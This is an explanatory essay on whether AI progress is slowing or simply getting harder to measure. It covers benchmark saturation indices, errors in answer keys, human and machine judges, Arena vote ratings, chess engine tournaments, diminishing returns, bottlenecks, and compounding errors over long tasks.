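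When every model fails a question, it is hard to tell whether the question is faulty or just difficult. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart when some models pass. On a difficult but sound question, stronger models should succeed more often than weaker ones. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models should be marked wrong more often, because more of them give the correct answer. Land and Bikel fitted each question's results twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if 0 fitted better.

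Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, combining the judgements of several strong models, classed 95% of the 200 questions with the strongest signal as mislabelled. A misconception shared by all those models could therefore count as an error in the answer key. Land and Bikel also traced some errors to older datasets, from which later benchmarks had copied the faulty answers unchanged. They acknowledge that a low *d* can also mean a question is beyond even the best current models, and only in that case would the low ceiling reflect a limit of AI.

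### Twenty-nine benchmarks out of sixty

Akhtar and colleagues tried to estimate how many benchmarks no longer separate the best models. They chose 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which developers had used in at least five reports, and 23 researchers recorded the age, size, format and origin of each. They use "stagnation" rather than "saturation" for cases where the best models' scores bunch together well below a test's maximum. Stagnation may end when better models arrive. In their summary of the study, they give the example of ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles on which stagnation ended after a breakthrough in how models work.

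They measured bunching with an index based on the best score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅, and the number of questions *n*:

SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*^α)

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between the two scores. If the first and fifth models tie, *R* is zero and the index is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues called saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. They found that 29 benchmarks, nearly half of those they studied, were saturated, including 14 in the very high category.

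The exponent α sets how much a benchmark's number of questions affects its index. With α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary standard error. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, so a benchmark with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. This choice can change a benchmark's category. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93%, its index is about 0.89 at α = 0.5, which is in the high category, and about 0.03 at α = 1, which is in the low category.

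The study's five case-study benchmarks show the same sensitivity. The last column shows the result of applying α = 1 to the published figures.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
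| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity across all 60 benchmarks. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 hardly changed the benchmarks' order (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 stayed in the same category, out of five. A higher α always lowers the index, so raising it could only reduce the count of 29.

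Setting α = 1 can understate saturation, so the recomputed values don't by themselves show that the headline is wrong. If five equally good models answered separate sets of questions, luck alone would typically put the first about 1.6 ordinary standard errors ahead of the fifth. With α = 1, the index for that gap is about 0.07, which would count as low saturation even though the models are identical. MATH-500 has a gap of only 1.4 standard errors and a best score of 99.2%, so the label "very high" seems right and the recomputed 0.14 misleading. On large benchmarks, however, the default overstates saturation. With 10,000 questions and scores of 95% and 93%, the gap is about six ordinary standard errors, far too large for luck, but the index is still 0.70. LiveCodeBench, whose gap is almost three standard errors, may also be wrongly counted among the 29.

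So the "nearly half" figure depends heavily on a setting that Akhtar and colleagues chose for convenience. Their ranking of benchmarks is more reliable, and so are comparisons between kinds of benchmark, with some reservations.

Age and size predicted the index most consistently. Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age remained one of the most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. They suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target. But ordinary progress would produce the same pattern, because scores on any fixed test level off as models improve. Larger benchmarks had lower indices, partly because having more questions makes it possible to detect smaller differences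 between models. But the formula for the index also includes *n*, so some of this result was guaranteed.

Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference:

- Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones. There were only four of them, however, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.
- Benchmarks that require a written answer did no better than multiple-choice ones. This comparison is more convincing, with 31 in one group and 28 in the other.
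- Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- Benchmarks with more citations had higher indices, but the association was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for age.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the 20 without, which is expected if faults lower the highest score a model can reach. But those 40 were also nearly two years older on average, so people have had more time to find mistakes in them.

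The index has a more basic limitation for explaining plateaus. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they used the best score so far, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. The most saturated of their five case studies is LiveBench, where the top scores are around 79%. They interpret this as stagnation, but if a fifth of LiveBench's questions were faulty, the same scores would be nearly perfect. Only an audit like the one at OpenAI could determine which explanation is right.

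Even a test with no errors in its answer key can have a low ceiling. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that some questions don't contain enough information to determine the expected answer. More context can sometimes supply what is missing, such as a fact or the user's preferences. But in creative writing, what makes an answer good depends partly on the reader, so no model could satisfy everyone. When Majumdar applied the index to different kinds of work, the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks also had high indices, but their top scores were well below the maximum. This fits Majumdar's argument, but it would also fit a real limit in the models' writing or graders' inability to distinguish good writing from better writing.

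## How judges lose the ability to tell better from worse

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that this makes it extremely hard to write a program that scores the replies. People or other models judge them instead. If the judges can't tell a good reply from a better one, scores stop rising even when they are well below the maximum.

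David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* (March 2026), expects this to happen in many fields as AI overtakes the best humans. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many tasks have no answer key, so human judgement decides what counts as good work.
2. A judge cannot reliably rank performances that all exceed what the judge can check.
3. Progress past that level therefore goes unseen, or the judge scores it as error.

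In Manheim's example of progress scored as error, a model finds cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. Suppose doctors label 1,000 scans and mark 50 as cancer, but another 10 patients have tumours too faint to see. A model that reproduces the doctors' labels scores 100%. A better model that flags all 60 patients scores 99%, with ten apparent false alarms. A year later the ten tumours are visible, and anyone who went back to the old scans would find that the first model missed a sixth of the cancers, but Manheim doubts that anyone would check.

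With treatments, the mistake might go unnoticed. Doctors would reject a prescription they believed harmful, and a patient who never takes a drug provides no evidence about it. A trial could settle the matter, but someone would first have to take the suggestion seriously. These cases are hypothetical, and Manheim doesn't name a current model that doctors have rated lower for giving correct answers.

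### Chess after the grandmasters

Chess engines overtook their human judges. In 1970 the best programs could win some tournaments but were no match for grandmasters. A grandmaster could have graded their moves, and Manheim thinks the grades would have tracked the programs' strength for decades. By the late 1990s the grades would have stopped being reliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won games. Ten years later, when every serious engine was better than any human, an engine could have received lower grades as it improved.

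People can see who won a chess game without understanding the moves, so engines play each other and their makers rank them by results. These games also showed when progress was modest. According to Manheim, they are how people know that engines became vastly better than the best humans only about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

Draws can make it hard to tell which of two chess engines is stronger. TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, warns that when very strong, closely matched engines play long games from balanced positions, the draw rate approaches 90%. If 95 games of a 100-game final are draws, one engine may win the title by three wins to two, which could easily be luck.

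TCEC therefore starts its top games from unbalanced positions. In the normal starting position, engines put White ahead by about 0.15 to 0.20, where 1 is roughly the value of a pawn. The second-highest stage typically uses positions that favor one side by 0.50 to 0.80, and in the final the advantage sometimes exceeds 1.00. Each engine plays both sides of every opening, so neither benefits from the imbalance.

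Starting games from unbalanced openings can reveal differences between chess engines that don't show up in balanced positions. Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes a final in which the engines Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70 games. The organisers had arranged the openings from least to most unbalanced, and Stockfish won the last 30 games by nine wins to three. That result could be luck, but Stockfish had also pulled away late in the previous final.

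Too much imbalance in an opening also hides differences between engines, because whichever engine gets the better side wins. Openings, like exam questions, are most informative when the outcome is uncertain. Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists the first 50 games of the May 2026 final between Stockfish and a newcomer called Reckless. Only 19 were draws, but in 11 of the 25 openings the same colour won both games, and in another five both games were drawn, so 16 openings did not separate the engines. Stockfish won eight of the other nine, a result that two equal engines would produce only about 4% of the time.

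The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) expects draws to become harder to avoid as engines improve. Two perfect players would draw every theoretically drawn position and win one game each from any other position if they played it from both sides, so no choice of opening could put one ahead. But that would be a limit of the game, and the engines really would be equally good at it.

### How votes become ratings

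Everyday chat has no checkmate, so the closest equivalent to a chess match is a vote. LMArena, the site on which GPT-5 took first place by a slight edge, is now called Arena. It turns votes into ratings with a formula that also serves for chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

*R*_A and *R*_B are the two models' ratings, and a tie usually counts as half a win. The formula gives the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question, and a computer fits the ratings to the votes in the same way. Equal ratings give each model an even chance of winning, a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it odds of ten to one.

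Arena's (2026) leaderboard of 22 November was based on 9.2 million votes. Its top ten models scored between 1,501 and 1,527, so voters would be expected to prefer the first to the tenth only 54% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 1,503, and its Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 1,502. The whole scale is compressed. In an undated price list from Arena, a small Alibaba model scored 1,382 and the leader scored 1,506. The small model cost 1/250 as much to use, but voters would still be expected to prefer it to the leader about a third of the time.

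Easy questions and voters who can't judge the answers are bigger problems than noise. About 700 direct votes would be enough to tell a 54% win rate from 50%, but more votes don't help if the questions are easy or the voters can't judge the answers. Wildeford compared typical voters to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. Suppose voters prefer the newer of two models 75% of the time on demanding prompts, a lead of 191 rating points, and split evenly on easy prompts because both answers are fine. If one prompt in ten is demanding, the newer model wins 52.5% of all votes and its lead shrinks to 17 points. If half the voters on demanding prompts also can't follow the answers and choose at random, the lead drops to about 9 points.

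Arena has some evidence that demanding prompts and better voters widen the gaps between models. In November 2025 it introduced a separate ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were practically tied in the general ranking, at 1,460 and 1,465. In the expert ranking they scored 1,545 and 1,440, so Opus would win about 65% of the time. The gap between OpenAI's generations widened too. The company's reasoning models, including the GPT-5 series, scored 14 to 35 points higher in the expert ranking than in the general one, and the GPT-4 family scored 13 to 39 points lower.

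That comparison changes both the prompts and the voters, so we can't tell which matters more. Experts may also have their own tastes. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points among experts without extended reasoning but only 52 with it, which is odd if experts are just better at judging capability. Still, someone who read only the general ranking in late 2025 would have underestimated how much OpenAI's models had improved for expert users.

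### Voters who become harder to please

Judges can also mislead by raising their standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters could choose a winner, call a tie, or say that both answers were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier ones.

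Across the whole site, this almost completely hid the models' progress. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Anyone who measured progress by how often voters were satisfied would have seen a plateau.

The rise barely shrank when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty. But they did not have the text of the prompts, so they can't completely rule out that harder prompts caused it. They also can't say whether voters wanted more or had become better at spotting flaws.

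Relative judgements held up much better. When voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and this share did not change in 2024. That counts against the idea that the public was losing its ability to rank the models of that period, but it doesn't show that voters can rank the much stronger models of 2026.

Rising standards may still affect rankings. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues computed, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each side. Suppose 64% of votes pick a winner and the better model gets two thirds of them, which gives it a 75-point lead. If the share that picks a winner falls to 50% because voters reject more answers, the lead falls to 58 points, though neither model has changed.

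### Expert panels and machine judges

Replacing the public with experts helps up to a point. Some evaluators started selecting their judges years ago. An interview in Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing* suggests they did so because models were already outperforming unselected crowd workers. But experts are scarce. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on executive decisions, concluded that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work. It also warned that a new panel would give different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes infeasible as the original experts become unavailable. A panel like this can rank one year's models fairly well but is poorly suited to showing whether the next year's are better.

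Experts also disagree with each other. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats their disagreement as more than noise, because experts may interpret quality differently. A model could then improve by one expert's standard but not by another's.

Machine judges are cheap enough to rerun on every new model, but they are not yet good substitutes for human experts. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 active researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on AI-written research proposals. Fourteen machine judges agreed with the researchers' preferences on overall quality only 60% to 73% of the time.

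Making a machine judge fairer can make it less sensitive. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, told judges to ignore presentation, such as how an answer formats its citations. The strictest instructions reduced the win rate of worse answers with citations from as much as 50.5% to zero. But some judges began to declare ties when one answer was moderately better. They still judged conflicts over correctness with at least 93% accuracy. An evaluator who switched to such a judge between two model releases could mistake the extra ties for a slowdown in AI progress.

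### Progress that most users never see

In June 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the year since GPT-4 had brought only marginal improvements, and predicted that the next generation would disappoint. Seven months later, in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, he wrote, "I now think I was wrong." He changed his mind mainly because of the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

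Lovely (2025) argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that progress had moved into science, programming and AI research, where most users never look. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest PhD-level science questions, and by September 2024 o1 had overtaken human experts on them. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Ordinary users still encountered chatbots that could not count the letters in "strawberry". When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, many mainstream news sites ignored it, and several ran headlines about AI slowing down.

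Leaked solutions probably explain some of the SWE-bench gain, given what OpenAI later found, but hardly all of it. Lovely withdrew his prediction, but GPT-5 did disappoint many people, even though it was on trend. That fits his later account fairly well.

Lovely's point is easy to confuse with Manheim's. The progress Lovely describes was invisible to people who never set such tasks, but the tests picked it up because the tasks had answers. A sceptic in January 2025 could have looked up the scores. Manheim is worried about work for which no such scores exist, and there the sceptic would have nothing to look up. (Some users see the improvement perfectly well and have no use for it, which is a separate matter.)

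### Where checking is easier than producing

How much AI progress goes unnoticed depends on how well people can check work they could not have produced. Often they can check quite a lot of it. For example, few people can find the two prime factors of 8,633 in their heads, but most can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

Good work is easiest to recognize in mathematics, because a program that checks formal proofs works just as well when the prover is smarter than any human. Manheim accepts that people will probably know when AI becomes superhuman at mathematics. However, the program can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving.

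Running a program is a good way to judge it when the goal is a number, such as its speed. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends optimisation tasks, such as making numerical programs faster, because scores can exceed a human baseline. Timing two programs shows which is faster, even if no human could have written either. Other qualities of code, such as security, are harder to check. In the part of Arena described in Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, users vote on which of two models built the better website, and a voter who likes the page may not notice that its code is insecure.

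Evaluators can still check forecasts against later outcomes, and diagnoses too if someone follows up the patients. But if a diagnosis from a scan takes a year to confirm, the model's maker has probably replaced the model by then. The conditions in which a system is used can also limit what outcomes show. Manheim considers AI-driven cars superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents, but since they obey the speed limit, their record can't show whether they would still be safer than human drivers at much higher speeds.

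None of this helps much with management, research proposals or most writing. Persuasion has outcomes that are easy to count, but counting one kind of outcome would not measure persuasion in general. *Superhuman isn't well specified* imagines a system that is superhuman at getting people to donate $5 but worse than a human at getting them into rehab. The essay also suggests that many valuable abilities, including the soft skills of a remote worker, are more like persuasion than like chess.

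Evaluators can still catch some errors in such fields by looking for contradictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his record. At least one answer in each pair must be wrong, so evaluators can detect an error without knowing which answer it is in. Fewer contradictions would be limited evidence of improvement, because an engine that rated every chess position as equal would never contradict itself.

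## The case that extra capability is worth less and less

A user can see that a new model is better and still have no use for the improvement. If enough users are in that position, the value people get from AI will level off while capability keeps rising.

The argument is that most of the tasks people bring to AI are easy, and that once a model does a task well, doing it better adds little. Suppose someone uses a model to draft 100 routine letters. If it gets 60 right, the person has to fix 40. A better model that gets 97 right leaves three to fix, so even a perfect successor could save only three more corrections. If most use is like this, current models already provide most of the value, and later ones will mainly help a minority with unusual problems. Altman made this kind of claim in his remark about chat.

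### Tacos and supersonic airliners

*When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares language models to airliners. By the mid-1960s airliners had been getting faster and bigger for years. Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, and the 747 was more of a sideline. Sixty years later airliners still largely resemble the 747. Engineers knew how to build faster planes, but halving transatlantic flight times was not worth the extra cost and noise.

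Raffel wonders whether language models will go the same way. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model grows about fivefold a year, and he finds it hard to imagine better models bringing groundbreaking benefits in areas where models are already quite helpful. Someone who wants a taco recipe, for example, doesn't need a model that can settle conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He also points to reports that small models, which people can run on their own computers, are becoming nearly as useful for coding as the best commercial models of late 2025.

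One of Raffel's examples comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a simple bug in an app's interface. Fable built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, and eventually fixed the bug by changing two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He may be right, but judging how much effort a job deserves is part of being capable, so a more capable model might also have found the two lines sooner.

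Raffel also asks what extra capability provides in such cases other than the ability to be lazy. In asking this, Raffel concedes quite a lot, since most tools are meant to save people effort.

The comparison with airliners is weakest on cost. A supersonic airline pays for the extra fuel on every flight, while an AI company trains a model once and can spread the expense over all its users. Raffel cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, falling to an eighth after two years. He takes this as a reason to shrink good-enough models instead of building bigger ones. But the same trend would make today's most expensive capabilities cheap enough for uses where they now cost too much.

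Some tasks also have a limit on how well anyone can do them. Noah Smith collects several versions of this idea in an essay that Asia Times republished in 2026. François Chollet, a researcher who specialises in measuring AI, compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real tasks have a high irreducible error, caused by randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained human forecasters on questions such as who will win an election. If nobody could name the winner more than 70% of the time from the information available beforehand, a forecaster who is right 68% of the time could improve by at most two percentage points.

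Smith thinks AI could still deliver huge gains in productivity even if this is true. Companies can run as many copies of a model as they have computers for, and a model can look for patterns in more data than any person could hold in mind. Neither advantage requires the model to be much cleverer than a person. But his reply is about the value of AI as a whole, and it doesn't address how much a slightly better model adds.

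### When something else sets the pace

Even a hard task may gain little from a better model if most of the work is waiting. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei points out that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He proposes thinking about intelligence in the same way and asking about its marginal returns, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five things that he thinks can hold progress back: slow experiments, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, people, and the laws of physics.

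Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less over time as it is used to get around them, though never around physical laws. He therefore doesn't conclude that intelligence will soon stop being useful. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but less than people might imagine, because of these decreasing returns. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay, one reader objected that nobody can be confident such bottlenecks are unavoidable. This is a fair objection to any fixed list of bottlenecks, although it doesn't show that any particular one can be avoided.

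Computer scientists have a formula for the effect of a bottleneck, known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *s* of a project go *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *s*), however large *k* gets. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them for analysis and writing and six for laboratory results and permissions. If AI does the analysis and writing ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks. If it does them a hundred times as fast, the project takes 6.04 weeks. The first tenfold improvement saves 3.6 weeks and the second saves about two and a half days.

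The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out a similar limit for research budgets. About a third of spending on research and development goes on things other than labour. With bottlenecks as strong as in Amdahl's law, machines that became infinitely good at everything in that third would multiply the rate of progress by only

(1 − 1/3)⁻² = 2.25

This is more than the 1.5 that Amdahl's law gives for a share of one third, because a laboratory can move money from tasks that have become cheap to those that are still slow. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, and the rest need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the limit is 1.44.

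Jones has some evidence that bottlenecks are this strong. A computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. An earlier study he coauthored estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the median estimate was close to Amdahl's law. However, that study used differences between the people on research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

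These limits apply to machines that get better at a fixed set of tasks. More capable models usually also take on new tasks, which raises the limit in Jones's results. If infinitely good machines took over a quarter of what human researchers do now, the limit would rise from 2.25 to 4. If they took over 90%, it would rise to 225. In the ten-week project, a system that could run the laboratory would shorten the six weeks that faster analysis doesn't affect.

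So bottlenecks are a good reason to expect little from a model that only does the same jobs better. The next model may also take over some of the remaining tasks, so bottlenecks are a weaker reason to expect little from it, unless no model can do those tasks. Jones expects the answer to vary by field. Pure mathematics and software design are nearly all thinking, so a superhuman system could speed them up enormously, but drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments.

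### Where the value lies

The value of the next improvement depends on which tasks it enables the AI to do. In a simple model, each kind of task has a value *v*, which the user gets if the AI succeeds, and a chance of success *p*. The total value is the sum of *v* × *p* over all the tasks.

If *p* follows the logistic formula from item response theory, a small rise in ability adds value in proportion to the sum of

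*v* × *p*(1 − *p*)

So tasks behave like test questions: the ones that count most are those at which the model has an even chance.

This invented example has three kinds of task. Recipes have difficulty 0 and a total value of 100, long coding jobs have difficulty 3 and a value of 300, and research has difficulty 8 and a value of 1,000. The table shows how much value each one-unit rise in ability adds, with each figure rounded separately.

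| Rise in ability | Recipes | Long coding jobs | Research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 7 | 69 | 4 | 81 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 45 | 29 | 75 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.4 | 22 | 72 | 94 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.1 | 3 | 231 | 235 |

Someone who only wants recipes gains 7 from the first of these steps and 0.4 from the step between 5 and 6, and would be right to say that better models have become nearly worthless to them. But the total gain rises from 81 to 94 over the same period, because the models are getting closer to being able to do research.

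This result depends on the example's assumption that there is a lot of valuable work at difficulty 8. If research has difficulty 12 instead, the rise from 2 to 3 adds 77 and the rise from 5 to 6 adds only 24. The gain from each step falls as low as 13 before it starts to grow again. Someone living through that stretch would see the gains shrinking, and could not tell from the value of past improvements whether they would grow again. Raffel's argument holds only if there is little valuable work at the difficult end of the range, or if that work is too expensive to reach. He gives a reason to worry about the expense, but his examples of tasks that models already do well can't show how much valuable work is left.

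The model also assumes that a failure costs nothing, which favours the pessimists. Suppose a firm saves $10 each time an AI handles a request correctly and loses $500 each time it makes a mistake. At 98.2% accuracy, the firm gains $820 per thousand requests. At 99.3%, it gains $6,430. An improvement of about one percentage point, on a task the AI already did well, makes it nearly eight times as profitable. So the claim that doing a task better adds little fails where mistakes are expensive and nobody checks the work.

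### Long chains of easy steps

Small improvements can also matter because they compound over long tasks. If any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model could handle tasks ten times as long.

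*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models carry out long sequences of trivial steps. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge of the world, so mistakes had to come from carrying out the steps.

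Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of the totals right within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones in the same family, although their first-step scores were nearly the same.

Sinha and colleagues then tested leading models that reason before answering. This time they gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, whose launch had disappointed many people a month earlier, managed 2,176 words, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each step fails independently, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Claude about 99.95%. A test of single steps would need about 14,000 questions per model to tell those two apart.

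The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and always fatal, and neither is generally true. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only to illustrate the idea, and their experiment contradicts the assumption of independence. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have had an even chance of reaching 69 turns, so Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate as it went along. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. Larger models were still prone to it, but Qwen models that reason before answering were not. The formula overstates how far a model can get when mistakes lead to more mistakes.

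Models that notice and repair their mistakes can complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do harm, it can finish about as long a task as a model that makes mistakes in 0.1% of steps and repairs none. Better checking would therefore be as valuable as better accuracy, and a benchmark of short questions might not detect either improvement. Mistakes also cluster. If half of all tax returns involve a rule that the model misunderstands, it can't complete more than half of them correctly, however accurate it becomes on everything else.

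Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on their sums is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real tasks. Real tasks involve many possible actions, and several different plans may be correct. Their economic claim is that employers often pay people for their time, so if an AI system's value comes from the length of the tasks it can complete, short tests understate the value of improving it. But length is valuable only if somebody wants a long task done, and a model that could add up a million numbers without a mistake would be worth no more than a spreadsheet.

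Compounding errors are nevertheless a serious problem for the idea of "good enough". A model may be good enough to answer one question but far too unreliable to work through a thousand dependent ones, and the improvement it needs for the longer task would barely show on single questions.

### Whether high ability stops paying in people

Psychologists have long debated a similar claim about people, the threshold hypothesis, which holds that above a certain level, often put at an IQ of 120, further ability makes little difference to what a person achieves. Supporters can point to a study that Lewis Terman began in 1921, which followed teenagers with high IQs. *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) reports that the group produced only a few esteemed scientists, and that Terman had rejected two boys who later won Nobel Prizes, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez.

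The psychologist Julian Stanley suspected that Terman had used the wrong test. In 1972 he gave 450 bright children aged 12 to 14 the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college-admissions exam for 16- to 18-year-olds. This began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed about 5,000 people for decades. Because the exam was meant for much older students, it could distinguish very able children from exceptional ones. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) puts the cutoff for the top 1% at 390 points out of a possible 800.

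The study found no threshold within the top 1%. Researchers divided more than 2,300 participants into quarters by their scores at about age 13. Over 25 years later, 13.2% of the top quarter held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter, and 10.5% of the top quarter had incomes in the top 5%, compared with 4.8% of the bottom. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence* describes the top quarter as 3.01 times more likely to obtain patents, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the shares is about 2.8.

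Education doesn't seem to account for the difference. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). In each group, those with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who direct the study, conclude that "more ability is better", though other things matter too. Two broader reviews also cast doubt on a threshold. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, found little consistent evidence for one in research on creativity, and *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* found almost as many different thresholds as studies.

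Income data are less consistent. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used military test scores for 59,000 Swedish men and found that average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. But *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary draft, found no plateau in largely comparable data on Finnish men, whose average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings scale. Terviö could not explain why the two countries differ.

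The Swedish result is also weaker evidence against the value of ability than it looks. It shows how able people are at each level of pay, but we need to know how much people earn at each level of ability. If luck or family connections decide who gets the very highest salaries, top earners could be no more able than the people just below them, even though extra ability raises most people's pay. Terviö ran the comparison in both directions for Finnish men and found that average earnings rose with scores across the whole range, most steeply near the top.

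These findings don't transfer easily to AI. In one group of 563 participants from the American study, Clynes reports, SAT scores accounted for only about 11% of the variation in patents and publications, so other factors explain most of the differences among high achievers. The data are also correlations over a narrow range of human ability. People compete for a limited number of top incomes and university posts, where being slightly better than a rival can bring a large reward. A company can copy a model as often as it likes, so high ability in a model may not stay scarce enough to bring such a reward.

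People can also choose work that suits their ability. A child with an exceptional SAT score can grow up to do research that few others could do, and the study measured achievements of that kind, not whether the same people became better at writing routine letters. Users choose a chatbot's tasks, and someone who asks it for recipes does not start asking it research questions just because the model has improved.

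## Whether any scale can show that progress has slowed

Someone who gets less out of each new model may suspect that the models' capability is rising more slowly. This is harder to check than whether capability has stopped rising. A tester can check for a stop by ranking a new model against an old one, but checking for a slowdown means comparing this year's gain with last year's, which requires a scale with units of equal size.

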